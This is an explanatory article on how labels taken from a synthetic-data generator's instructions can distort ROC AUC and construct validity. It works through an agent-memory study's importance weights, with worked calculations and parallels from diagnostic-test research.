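# Validity risks when synthetic evaluation labels come from the generator's own specification

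## What does it mean for the generator's instructions to supply the correct labels?

To evaluate an AI system, researchers compare its output with labels, which are answers they treat as correct. Having people write and label test items is slow, so many researchers get a language model to write the items instead. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 31.2% included model-generated items. In some evaluations with model-generated items, the label comes from the instructions given to the model.

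Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chat assistant can pick out the parts of a conversation worth remembering. She tells a language model to write a filler turn, meaning a message with nothing worth keeping. The model writes "Thanks, that helps!" and a script labels the message unimportant without anyone judging it. The label is almost certainly right, but only because the model followed her instruction and the message fits her idea of filler, neither of which she checked.

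A generation specification is the prompt, template or plan that sets out what the model should write, and a specification label is a label copied from it. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) used specification labels to divide 483 generated chat turns into substantive turns, which were meant to carry content worth keeping, and filler turns, which were meant not to.

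### From the instruction to the thing that matters

In the case of "Thanks, that helps!", four things happen to agree: the label the researcher intended, the text the model produced, the judgement a reader would make of that text, and the property the researcher cares about. That property is importance, or how much a piece of information is worth keeping in memory for later use. In other cases, any of the four can fail to match the next.

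The generated text may not match its intended label. A model asked again for filler might write, "Thanks, that helps! I'll leave out the peanuts, since I'm allergic." The turn would still be labeled unimportant, even though the allergy is among the most useful things a meal-planning assistant could store. The same problem can occur in sentences written to express a given opinion about a given feature of something, such as a restaurant. *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model may change the feature or get the opinion wrong, and therefore reports how many of 1,800 generated examples kept their intended labels. Another model judged those examples, so the count can help flag problems but can't replace a human reader's check.

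How people label a text can depend on how much of the conversation they see. Someone who sees only "Yes, the second one" will probably call it filler, but someone who also sees the assistant's previous message, asking which of two dates to book for an operation, will not. A human label is the label people give the finished text without seeing the specification label, since a reader who knows that a turn was meant as filler may find filler in it. Label disagreement occurs when the specification label and the human label differ on the same text.

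Readers can agree about whether a conversation turn is worth remembering and still be wrong. "My sister got married in Bath and it rained all day" sounds memorable because it has a person, a place and an event in it, but most assistants will never need it again. "It's in the blue folder" sounds trivial, but a whole task may depend on it three weeks later. *SLICE-Mem* (2026), which describes a system for deciding what an agent should store, explicitly recognizes that a turn can mention personal information without adding anything useful to memory, while a short reply can revise a plan. Its criterion is whether keeping the turn may improve later continuity, personalization, factual consistency or the completion of a plan. *Learning What Not to Forget* (Lia and Mazumder, 2026) depends even less on a reader's judgment, using a later-use label that counts a piece of history as relevant if the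 system later used it.

Whether the allergy turn is labeled correctly depends on what the memory is for, so someone has to state the criterion for importance first. The label "unimportant" is a bad mistake for an assistant that plans meals. It may be correct for one that only repairs spreadsheets, but only by luck, because the model departed from its instruction and the departure happened not to matter.

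Even if all four things match on every generated turn, the evaluation may still mislead because real users write differently from the model. This separate problem is text mismatch, and asking people to relabel the generated turns, however carefully, cannot detect it.

### Labels made before the text and labels made after it

A specification label is set before the text is written. This process can be much more careful than a bare instruction to write filler. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a script fixes the facts, a model turns them into chats and emails, and a checker confirms that each planted fact appears. The checker does not look for things the model added, so it would miss the peanut allergy.

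Researchers can also have a model label the text after it is written. In *SLICE-Mem*, three "teacher" models each receive the same rubric, the turn and some of the messages before it. Each decides yes or no on whether to store the turn, and gives a confidence, short excerpts and a rationale. Such a label at least depends on the words in the turn, but it also depends on the criterion the labelling model applies, which may not be the one the researcher intended.

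Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) discuss that difficulty in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, which concerns tests for fluent but false statements by language models. These tests usually compare a model's answer with a short reference answer. Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, the reference is "Mary Shelley", and the model answers "Mary Shelley, who published it in 1818". The date makes this answer a hallucination if every claim needs support in the reference, but not if the answer only has to be free of false claims. Even the mechanical rules vary. One paper that Valjakka and colleagues survey accepts an answer when its word-overlap score with the reference exceeds 0.3, while another sets the threshold at 0.5 in its main experiments, so an answer scoring 0.4 would be accepted under the first rule and rejected under the second.

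The last source of labels is people who read the finished text. For their own study, Valjakka and colleagues had one annotator label 900 answers and a second independently label 300 of them, and allowed both to look things up when the reference did not settle a claim. Because this work is slow, many projects mix sources. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports its mix more openly than most. Its contract tests use the decisions of working contract reviewers. In its code-quality benchmark, human scores cover 15 of 54 code directories, and the other 39 have scores from a model tuned to come within 0.3 of the human scores on average. A good result on most of that benchmark therefore means agreement with the tuned model, and the paper avoids calling the labels expert human labels.

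In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) used all three sources of labels. They needed passages with and without concepts such as ambition and envy to train small classifiers that detect those concepts in a model's internal activity. They instructed one copy of a model to write passages in which the concept was present and another copy to write passages in which it was absent, which gave each passage a specification label. They did not trust the passages to match these labels, so they had a separate prompted classifier relabel everything and kept only pairs whose two members received opposite labels. The final labels therefore came from a model, which the researchers checked against a small set they labelled by hand.

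The amount of human judgement varies by concept. Four annotators labelled 397 passages for ambition and 500 for envy, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 on each (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). Investigation and democracy had a single annotator. Two sensible readers could easily disagree about one of the passages printed as lacking democracy. Its residents "have every right to express concern", and the project's definition of democracy includes equal rights and leaders who answer to the people.

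Human labels are not a perfect standard either. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every "ground truth" results from choices, whether it comes from instruments, experts, crowds or synthetic data. One of their examples is a well-known dataset of mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous. The labels come from a field guide, but mushrooms of unknown edibility were labelled poisonous as a precaution, and the dataset no longer records which ones they were.

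Even if all labels are constructed, those that come from a generation specification differ in when they are assigned. The people behind the field guide had mushrooms to examine, whereas a specification label is fixed before the text exists. It therefore carries no information about the finished text beyond whatever effect the instruction had on it. That may be enough if the instruction worked, but the label alone can't show whether it did.

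### ROC AUC from nine pairs

Once the turns have labels, a researcher can test which measurable features, such as a turn's length or its position in the conversation, separate the important turns from the rest. A feature used to score importance is called a signal. ROC AUC is the usual measure of how well a signal separates two classes, and a researcher can calculate it by hand for a small case.

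Here are three important turns, with their lengths in words:

- "My flight to Lisbon now leaves on Tuesday, not Thursday." (10)
- "Please always send invoices to Dana in accounts." (8)
- "Use the second address." (4)

And three unimportant ones:

- "Wow, it has been such a long day today." (9)
- "Okay, sounds good, thanks." (4)
- "Thanks, that helps!" (3)

Pairing every important turn with every unimportant one gives nine pairs. A pair scores 1 if the important turn is longer, 0.5 if the two are equally long, and 0 if the important turn is shorter.

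| Important turn | against 9 words | against 4 words | against 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 words | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 words | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The points add up to 6.5. Divided by nine pairs, that gives an ROC AUC of about 0.72. So if someone draws one important and one unimportant turn at random, the chance that the important one is longer, counting a tie as half, is 72%. In symbols, with X for the score of a random positive item (here an important turn) and Y for that of a random negative one:

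AUC = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explain this interpretation to radiologists. In their example, one reader rated brain scans from 109 patients on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pairing each of the 51 abnormal scans with each of the 58 normal ones gave 2,958 pairs. The total score was 2,642 points, for an AUC of 0.893.

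A value of 1 means every positive item outscores every negative one. A value of 0.5 means the signal does not help rank them. For example, if all six turns had the same length, every pair would tie, for a total of 4.5 out of 9. A value below 0.5 means negative items tend to outscore positive ones, and reversing the signal turns 0.3 into 0.7.

AUC is named for another way of calculating the same number. An assistant that uses length to decide what to store needs a threshold. If it stores every turn of at least eight words, it keeps two of the three important turns and one of the three unimportant ones. With a threshold of four words, it keeps all three important turns and two unimportant ones. Plotting the share of important turns kept against the share of unimportant turns kept, for every possible threshold, traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. AUC is the area under this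 curve, which for these six turns is again 6.5/9. It doesn't depend on any single threshold because the curve covers all of them. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every length would not change it.

AUC also does not depend on the share of positives. If the conversation contained ten copies of each unimportant turn, there would be 90 pairs and 65 points, and the AUC would still be 0.72. Other measures can change, such as the share of stored turns that are important. With the eight-word threshold, that share would fall from two of three to two of twelve. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) ran simulations with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives and found that the median AUC of a given classifier stayed constant.

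Their result holds only if the scores within each class keep the same distribution, a condition that matters for generated data. If we add three turns that consist only of "Ok." to the original six, length ranks nine more pairs correctly. The AUC rises to 15.5/18, or 0.86, even though length is no better at distinguishing the Lisbon flight from the long day. Richardson and colleagues saw the same rise when they added very low-scoring negatives to real antibody data. Whoever writes the instruction for filler turns has a good deal of control over how easy the filler is to spot.

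The count also uses the labels as given, and wrong labels can raise or lower the value. So a value of 0.72 for length doesn't show what length predicts. That is a question of construct validity, which is whether a measurement tracks the property it is named after. The question arises because importance is what social scientists call a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, can't be measured directly. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity for their benchmarks.

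Suppose a large set of generated turns, labeled from the specification, gave the same 0.72. The researcher would learn that the model tends to write longer turns when she asks for substance. To call length a sign of importance, she would also need a reason to think that the turns she asked to be substantive are the ones an assistant should remember.

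## How did one agent-memory study turn such labels into importance weights?

Kerestecioglu and colleagues needed labels for a memory system they were building for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over long periods and accumulate far more history than they can use at once. Their design, released as a preprint in May 2026, draws on research on human memory. For example, it has a "sleep phase" that removes duplicate memories and a form of forgetting in which similar memories compete. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, cites the study for this combination of mechanisms.

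A memory like this also needs a way to tell important turns from unimportant ones. The researchers chose four signals and used generated conversations to decide how much each should count.

### From 483 turns to four weights

A language model wrote 50 chat sessions on 14 topics. The sessions had 377 turns labeled substantive and 106 labeled filler in the specification, an average of about 7.5 and 2 per session.

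The four signals were a turn's length, position in the session, recency and embedding surprise. Embedding surprise estimates how unexpected a turn is using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

The researchers used ROC AUC to measure how well each signal separated substantive turns from filler. There were 377 turns of one kind and 106 of the other, giving 39,962 pairs to compare. Length had an AUC of 0.77, while recency, at 0.51, was barely better than chance. The final score weighted length at 0.363, position at 0.325 and recency at 0.019. If the weights add up to 1, that leaves 0.293 for embedding surprise.

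These figures fit a simple rule. Take each signal's AUC, subtract the 0.5 that a useless signal would get, and divide by the total for all four signals:

w_i = (AUC_i − 0.5) / Σ_j (AUC_j − 0.5)

Length is 0.27 above 0.5 and has a weight of 0.363, so the four excesses must add up to about 0.744. Multiplying that total by each of the other weights gives the other excesses.

| Signal | ROC AUC | Excess over 0.5 | Weight |
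|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.363 |
| Position | about 0.74 (inferred) | 0.24 | 0.325 |
| Embedding surprise | about 0.72 (inferred) | 0.22 | 0.293 |
| Recency | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.019 |

The AUCs for position and surprise are inferred from the rule, not taken from the study. The rule can be checked against recency, whose weight implies an AUC of 0.514, which rounds to the published 0.51. Two other obvious rules don't fit length's weight, which is about 19 times recency's. Weights proportional to the plain AUCs would make it only one and a half times as large, and weights proportional to the squared excesses over 0.5 would make it more than 300 times as large.

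Suppose each signal runs from 0 to 1 and a turn's importance is the weighted sum. "Use the second address" might score 0.2 for length, and a rambling story about someone's day might score 0.8. If the two turns tie on position and recency, the short one needs a surprise score about 0.74 higher, which is most of the scale, to match the story's importance.

The rule also evaluates each signal separately, so it can count the same information twice. Suppose the researchers had measured length in words and then added length in characters as a fifth signal. The two would have almost the same AUC, and each would get a weight of about 0.27. Length would then make up 53% of the score instead of 36%, even though the fifth signal added almost no information. Milder double counting could happen with the four actual signals if longer turns also tend to be more surprising.

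*Enhancing Long-term RAG Chatbots with Psychological Models of Memory Importance and Forgetting* (2024) used human labels instead to set the weights for a similar score. At least three annotators labelled each utterance as important or not in 300 pairs from a collection of real conversations and 200 pairs from chats between people and a chatbot. The researchers then fitted the weights of five measures to these labels. Arousal, or emotional intensity, got the largest weight.

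The signals differ too much to compare the weights directly, but judging by the labels, the two projects probably mean different things by "important". The chatbot project set the share of important items at 10%, to match earlier findings about what people remember of a conversation. In the generated sessions, 78% of turns are substantive, and a turn can have some content without being among the one in ten that a person would remember.

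### The sampling error of 0.77

Another 483 turns from the same generator would give a slightly different AUC for length. Hanley and McNeil provide a formula for the standard error, which describes how much the value would typically vary from sample to sample. With A for the AUC, n₁ for the number of substantive turns and n₀ for the number of filler turns, it is:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

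Q₁ is the chance that two random substantive turns are both longer than one random filler turn, and Q₂ is the chance that one random substantive turn is longer than two random filler turns. A researcher who doesn't have the individual lengths can use Hanley and McNeil's approximations, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). These assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that other plausible shapes gave similar standard errors.

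For an AUC of 0.77, Q₁ is 0.626 and Q₂ is 0.670. The numerator is 20.7 and the denominator is 39,962, so the standard error is about 0.023 and the 95% interval is roughly 0.73 to 0.81. If the other three signals stayed as they are, length's weight would range from 0.33 to 0.40 across that interval. The same calculation for recency gives an AUC interval of 0.45 to 0.57, which includes the chance level of 0.5, so recency may be of no use for separating these turns.

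The true intervals are probably wider, because the formula treats all 483 turns as independent. Bay, Glynn and colleagues (*Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data*, 2023) explain that this standard approach does not suit clustered data, such as two eyes from one patient or several patients from one family. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a review that used Hanley and McNeil's formula to fill in missing standard errors, gives a similar warning about patients with more than one lesion.

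Chat turns come in clusters too. The turns in one session share a topic, and a model that writes one chatty "thanks" may well write the next in the same style. In the extreme case, each session would count as only one substantive turn and one filler turn, giving 50 of each and an interval of 0.68 to 0.86. The right interval is probably between this one and the one that treats every turn as independent, and it could be calculated from the session-by-session data.

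The interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling turns produced by the same model under the same instructions. If the model tends to write short filler, it will do so in the next 483 turns as well. With 48,300 turns, the standard error of the AUC would fall to about 0.002, but every label would still come from the specification. The interval therefore doesn't show whether length is a sign of importance.

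### Why the researchers avoided benchmark data

Kerestecioglu and colleagues had a good reason to generate their own conversations. They planned to test their system on *LongMemEval* (2024), a benchmark of how well chat assistants answer questions about long conversation histories, and they didn't want information from the test to influence the system (leakage).

Suppose a researcher tries fifty sets of weights on the benchmark's 500 questions and publishes the best score. The winning set may be better than the others, but part of its score will also come from a chance fit to those questions, which won't carry over to new users. Choosing a threshold this way, such as the importance score below which the system forgets a turn, can cause the same problem. Kerestecioglu and colleagues set all their thresholds using generated text instead, so they could not have chosen a value because it suited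 a test question. This makes their later benchmark scores more trustworthy.

But labels can be free of leakage and still be invalid. Suppose one generation specification asks for brief pleasantries as filler and detailed requests as substance, while another asks for long, aimless anecdotes as filler and terse commands as substance. Neither contains anything from a benchmark, so neither leaks. Under the first, length would have an AUC well above 0.5, and calibration would lead the agent to value long turns. Under the second, the AUC would be well below 0.5, so the rule would give length a negative weight and the agent would value short turns instead.

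Choosing between them requires knowing what real users write and which parts of it an agent needs. Benchmark questions are one imperfect source of that knowledge, but the researchers had deliberately set them aside. The specification alone therefore defined importance, with no outside check for mistakes.

### How short filler would give length a high weight

Suppose the model usually writes short filler like "Thanks, that helps!" and long substantive turns like the message about the Lisbon flight. Length will then have a high AUC, and the weighting rule will give it a large weight. The running agent will therefore score long turns higher, so "Use the second address" can score lower than the story about someone's day.

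The preference for long turns starts with the kind of text the model generates as filler, without anyone deciding that long turns are more important. Length would then be a construction cue, a feature that separates the classes because of how the data was made.

The AUC of 0.77 may also reflect a pattern found in real conversations. Real people write short thanks too, and explaining a change of flight usually takes more words than acknowledging one, so length may be a reasonable, if crude, sign of importance. The study gives no evidence that 0.77 is too high, and specification labels can lower an AUC as well as raise it. However, either explanation would produce the same figure.

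The weights would change quite a lot if the way the data was constructed mattered. For example, if length had an AUC of only 0.65 in real conversations and the other signals kept their values, length's weight would fall from 0.363 to 0.24, and position would have the largest weight, at 0.39. The 0.65 is hypothetical, since nobody has measured these signals on matching real conversations.

A position score that works well on generated sessions might also be much less useful on real ones because of text mismatch, even if every label in the generated data is correct. A model that writes a whole session may tend to end it with a polite goodbye, which would put filler at the end, while many real users just close the window when they have what they need.

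### What the benchmark results reveal about the weights

Kerestecioglu and colleagues tested the finished system on two quite different kinds of data. Good performance might seem to show that the weights are right.

One test used 13,000 issues, mostly things like bug reports and feature requests, and 120,000 events from the development of VS Code, a code editor. The system achieved a retention precision (roughly, the share of retained memories that were worth retaining) of 97.2%, against 75.4% for the baseline. It also reduced the size of the memory store by 58%.

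This is a large improvement, but the researchers credit most of it to deduplication. An issue tracker contains many repeated events, and a system can discard the copies without knowing whether the original is important. The researchers also acknowledge that retention precision is a stand-in for usefulness, because the VS Code data has no questions for an agent to answer. They are building an agent that sorts incoming issues so they can measure usefulness more directly.

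The other test was *LongMemEval*, which covers abilities such as combining facts from several sessions and tracking facts that change. In its larger version, the M-tier, each question comes with 475 sessions, or about 4,900 turns. The system answered 70.1% of questions correctly when it could keep 200,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). A simple baseline that searched the raw history without consolidating it answered 71.2% correctly. The 95% intervals were 66.0% to 74.2% and 67.2% to 75.0%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

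The researchers conclude from this result only that their system does no harm on a benchmark it was not designed for, because LongMemEval's conversations contain little repetition for deduplication to remove. That seems fair, but the result also offers little support for the importance weights, since a system without them did just as well.

One result looks more encouraging. On the smaller version of the benchmark, which has 50 sessions per question, the system was 13.3 percentage points better at recalling users' preferences, but that category has only 30 questions, so the gain amounts to four questions. The researchers call it directional and also attribute it to deduplication.

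Importance weights should matter most when memory is small and the system has to discard most of what it has seen. The researchers tested smaller memories on the M-tier, and accuracy fell to 65.6% at 115,000 tokens, 49.2% at 50,000 and 38.8% at 25,000. The drop was especially steep for questions about what the user had said in a single session, where accuracy fell from 85.7% with the largest memory to 34.3% with the smallest. In such cases, the system had often discarded the one turn it needed.

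Poor weights could have contributed to those losses by favouring the wrong turns, but any system that keeps so little will lose many useful turns even with excellent weights. Separating the two explanations would require an ablation, a test that changes or removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes. Here, a researcher would hold the memory at 25,000 tokens and change only the weights, for example by giving all four signals a weight of 0.25. The study includes no such ablation.

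The researchers acknowledge other gaps in their limitations section. Their experiments do not isolate two of the six memory mechanisms, they did not measure how much the model grading the answers varies between runs, and they tested only two domains. They do not discuss the specification labels there, and they report no human check of them, although one person could label all 483 turns in about four hours at half a minute per turn. As of August 2026, Microsoft Research's page for the study still pointed to the preprint and gave the same results.

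## When do specification labels raise ROC AUC, and when do they lower it?

Specification labels can make the AUC for length too low or too high, depending on why the long turns are long. If the model writes more when a turn contains something people would want to keep, wrong specification labels hide part of the link between length and importance, and the AUC is too low. If the model writes more simply because the instruction asked for substance, the mislabelled turns still have the lengths expected from their labels, and the AUC is too high. If someone labelled the 483 turns by hand and disagreed with the specification on one in five, that rate alone wouldn't show whether the AUC would rise or fall when recalculated with her labels.

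The specification AUC uses the specification labels, and the human AUC uses human labels on the same texts. The calculations use the human label as the standard, although people can also be wrong about what an assistant will need.

### When length follows what people find important

Let 1 stand for substantive and 0 for filler. Two rates describe the disagreement:

a = P(human 0 | specification 1)

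b = P(human 1 | specification 0)

a is the share of the substantive pile that people call filler, and b is the share of the filler pile that people call substantive. We assume for now that length depends only on the human label. The turn about the peanut allergy would then tend to be as long as other turns that people call substantive, even though the instruction was to write filler.

To get the specification AUC, a researcher compares every turn in the substantive pile with every turn in the filler pile. There are four kinds of pair:

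| Turn from the substantive pile | Turn from the filler pile | Share of pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| people agree with its label | people agree with its label | (1 − a)(1 − b) | human AUC |
| people agree | people disagree | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| people disagree | people agree | a(1 − b) | ½ |
| people disagree | people disagree | ab | 1 − human AUC |

In the two middle rows, people put both turns in the same class, so either is equally likely to be the longer one. In the last row both labels are wrong, so the researcher compares the two turns the wrong way round. Multiplying each share by its score and adding up gives:

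specification AUC = (1 − a − b) × human AUC + (a + b)/2

It is easier to see what this does after subtracting 0.5 from both sides:

specification AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (human AUC − 0.5)

Label errors multiply the AUC's distance from 0.5 by 1 − a − b, where a and b are the fractions of labels in the two piles that people disagree with. If both fractions are 20%, an AUC of 0.85 against human labels becomes 0.71 against specification labels, because 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21. Only the sum of a and b matters, so 40% errors in the filler pile and none in the other would have the same effect. If a and b add up to 1, both piles contain the same mixture of turns and the AUC is 0.5 however good the signal is.

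*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this formula for any score and any two classes mixed by labelling errors in this way. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives the special case in which every label has the same chance p of being wrong. If the classes are also balanced, the two rates are equal and the noisy AUC is (1 − 2p) × AUC + p.

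Even if this kind of error affected one label in five, the agent-memory study's importance weights would still be right, apart from sampling error, if all four signals depended only on the human label. Every signal's excess over 0.5 would shrink by the same factor, which would cancel in the weighting rule. Menon and colleagues describe AUC as immune to this corruption because the score with the highest AUC on the corrupted labels also has the highest AUC on the clean ones. However, a researcher needs more data as a + b approaches 1, because the differences between signals become very small.

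The rate a is the share of turns labeled substantive that people would call unimportant, and b is the share of turns labeled filler that people would call important. Both can differ from the chance that a turn gets the wrong label. Suppose people would call 400 turns important and 100 unimportant, and the specification mislabels 10% of each group. The turns labeled substantive then include 360 important ones and 10 unimportant ones, so a is under 3%. The turns labeled filler include 90 unimportant ones and 40 important ones, so b is 31%. An AUC of 0.85 against human labels falls to 0.73 against the specification's labels, whereas using 10% for both rates in the formula would give 0.78. Menon and colleagues give the conversion between the two kinds of rate. The difference matters for the agent-memory data, where filler turns are less than a quarter of the total and a few important turns among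 them would raise b substantially.

### When length follows the instruction

Under the reverse assumption, the chance that the model writes long text for a turn depends only on the turn's specification label, regardless of how people later judge it. For example, a researcher has 100 turns labeled substantive and 100 labeled filler, and people disagree with 20 of the labels in each group. The model writes long text for 90% of the turns labeled substantive and 20% of those labeled filler.

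To keep the arithmetic short, let the signal be only whether a turn is long or short. Counting pairs as before then simplifies to:

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of important turns that are long − share of unimportant turns that are long)

With the specification labels, 90% of the substantive pile and 20% of the filler pile are long turns, and the AUC is 0.85. To find the human AUC, the researcher regroups the turns by human label. Of the 100 turns that people call important, 80 come from the substantive pile and 20 from the filler pile. Of these, 72 and 4 are long, for a total of 76. The 100 turns that people call unimportant include 18 long turns from the substantive pile and 16 from the filler pile, for a total of 34. The human AUC is therefore ½ + ½ × (0.76 − 0.34) = 0.71.

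If length instead follows human importance, so that 90% of the turns people find important are long, as are 20% of the others, the two AUCs swap values.

| Group of turns | Long turns if length follows the specification | Long turns if length follows human importance |
|---|---|---|
| Meant as substantive, people agree (80) | 72 | 72 |
| Meant as substantive, people disagree (20) | 18 | 4 |
| Meant as filler, people disagree (20) | 4 | 18 |
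| Meant as filler, people agree (80) | 16 | 16 |
| **Specification AUC** | **0.85** | **0.71** |
| **Human AUC** | **0.71** | **0.85** |

People agree with 80% of the specification labels in both columns, and kappa is 0.6 in both. Those figures alone don't show whether the specification labels raised or lowered the ROC AUC for length. The columns differ only in the 40 turns where the human and specification labels disagree.

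It's possible to say exactly how those turns matter. Let e be the disagreement rate in each pile, x the share of long turns among the contested turns meant as substantive, and y the share among the contested turns meant as filler. The uncontested turns are in the same class under both sets of labels, so they cancel, and for a long-or-short signal with equal piles:

specification AUC − human AUC = e(x − y)

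In the first column this is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.14, and in the second it is −0.14. Specification labels raise the AUC when the contested turns have lengths typical of their specification label, and lower it when the lengths are typical of the label people would give them.

Many contested turns will probably be borderline, such as "I might switch to decaf at some point." *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, a 2016 paper that extends the earlier AUC result, considers labels that are more often wrong for items near the boundary between two classes. If half the contested turns in each group were long, x and y would be equal and both AUCs would be 0.78, even though a fifth of the labels were in dispute.

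Ielanskyi and colleagues also separate random errors from systematic ones. They study methods that try to detect a language model's made-up answers by estimating how uncertain the model is. Researchers usually score these methods by their AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones, as labelled by an automatic grader. Random grading errors pull every method's AUC towards 0.5 in the same way, but a grader that is consistently wrong about certain answers can change which method scores highest.

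The equation for the systematic case assumes that every pair with one wrong label has a 50% chance of being ranked correctly. That is correct if mislabelled items score like the rest of their true class. In the first column of the table, the mislabelled turns score like the class they were wrongly assigned to, so the equation would give 0.74 instead of 0.85. It therefore misses most of the inflation in the case that matters most for generated text.

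Their experiment shows how much the choice of labels can matter. For each method, they looked for the grader that gave it the best result, while keeping the answers and the method's scores the same. One of the simplest methods uses only the length of the answer, on the theory that a model writes more when it lacks the answer. This method ranked among the top three on 31% of the datasets when judged by an average over several model graders, and on 56% with the most favourable grader.

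### Related problems in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have long known about this problem. They judge a new test against a reference standard, the best available way to establish who is ill, and report the test's sensitivity (the share of ill people who test positive) and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative). For a long-or-short signal, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. In the first column above, 90% of the turns meant as substantive are long and 80% of the turns meant as filler are short, which again gives 0.85. Much of the medical literature on faulty reference standards therefore applies here.

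Incorporation bias arises when the test result helps determine the reference diagnosis. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, explain that it raises both sensitivity and specificity. One of their examples is a study of a blood test for heart failure. Two cardiologists made the reference diagnosis without seeing the blood test result, but they saw each patient's chest x-ray. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the x-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. As Kohn and colleagues point out, this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight.

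An instruction to write "a short filler turn" would also make shortness part of the definition of filler, so a high AUC for length would show only that the model followed the instruction. Human labels can inflate the AUC for length too, if readers skim the turns and assume that long ones must contain something substantive.

Automatic labels can unintentionally depend on answer length. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that common implementations of BLEU, a word-overlap score that some researchers use to grade answers, return zero for any answer shorter than four words. "Mary Shelley" would be labeled a wrong answer to the question about *Frankenstein* only because it is two words long.

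The case is slightly different when an instruction asks for filler without mentioning length. Length is then not part of the label's definition, but filler and length may still be correlated in the model's output. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, draw a similar distinction for AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth on x-rays. Of the 44 studies they reviewed, 34 took their reference labels from someone's reading of the same x-ray or left the source unclear. The system's output played no part in those labels, so this is not incorporation bias in the strict sense. But when an x-ray fails to show a lesion, the reader and the system will both miss it and agree on the wrong answer.

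Alkhattab and Bokhary work out how much this could matter. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital x-ray revealed only 27% of the lesions that examination of the tissue confirmed. Suppose a system agrees with a human reader on 90% of the lesions the reader reports, and raises a false alarm on 2% of the teeth the reader calls healthy. If its output depends on the disease only through the reader's label, it finds this share of the real lesions:

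0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26

The calculation is the same as for the generated turns. There, 90% of the turns meant as substantive were long, as were 20% of those meant as filler. Of the turns that people judged important, 80% were meant as substantive and 20% as filler, so the share that were long was 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76. Alkhattab and Bokhary present their 26% as a scenario, since a real system might detect lesions that the reader missed or miss more of the same lesions as the reader. Similarly, the length of a real generator's text probably depends partly on the instruction and partly on what it ended up writing.

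*Using Directed Acyclic Graphs to Illustrate Common Biases in Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Lu and Dendukuri, 2026) presents such relationships as diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For tuberculosis in children, researchers may compare the results of a rapid genetic test with those of a laboratory culture, in which the bacteria are grown from a sample. Both methods tend to miss the disease when a sample contains few bacteria, so the diagram has arrows from the amount of bacteria to both results. A researcher who treats the culture as perfect will overestimate the rapid test's sensitivity.

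A specification label is itself a cause of the signal being evaluated. An instruction to write filler changes the text whose length the researcher measures, whereas a culture result doesn't change what the genetic test finds in the sample. The signal can therefore easily follow a label that people would reject.

Shared errors can raise or lower a test's apparent accuracy. Kohn and colleagues give the rule of thumb that an imperfect reference raises apparent accuracy if its errors are correlated with the test's, and lowers it if they are independent. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) shows that the direction can also depend on how common the disease is. In one of its examples, the test and the reference each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and their errors are moderately correlated. Comparing the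 test with this reference underestimates the test's sensitivity if the disease is rare and overestimates it if the disease is common, while the opposite happens to specificity.

The same point holds if the uncontested turns stay as they are, but 40% of the contested turns meant as substantive are long, and 70% of those meant as filler. The errors are positively correlated with length, since among the turns people find unimportant, 40% of those with the wrong label are long, against 20% of the others. Yet x − y is −0.3, so the specification AUC (0.75) is lower than the human AUC (0.81). The instruction has some influence on length, but people's idea of importance predicts length better, so the specification labels understate how well length predicts importance.

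Psychologists have a related idea called criterion contamination. Suppose a company gives applicants an aptitude test and asks their supervisors to rate them a year later. If the supervisors have seen the test scores, they may rate the high scorers more generously, and the test will seem to predict performance better than it does. The ratings are the criterion, and knowledge of the scores has contaminated them. With specification labels, the criterion influences the predictor instead, but the resulting correlation looks the same. The usual remedy for contaminated ratings is to keep the scores from the supervisors, but the specification can't be kept from the generator, which needs it to produce the intended kind of turn.

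### How far apart the two AUCs can be

A researcher may know how often people disagree with the specification labels but nothing about the disputed turns. She can still bound the resulting error in ROC AUC if the two label classes are the same size and have the same disagreement rate e.

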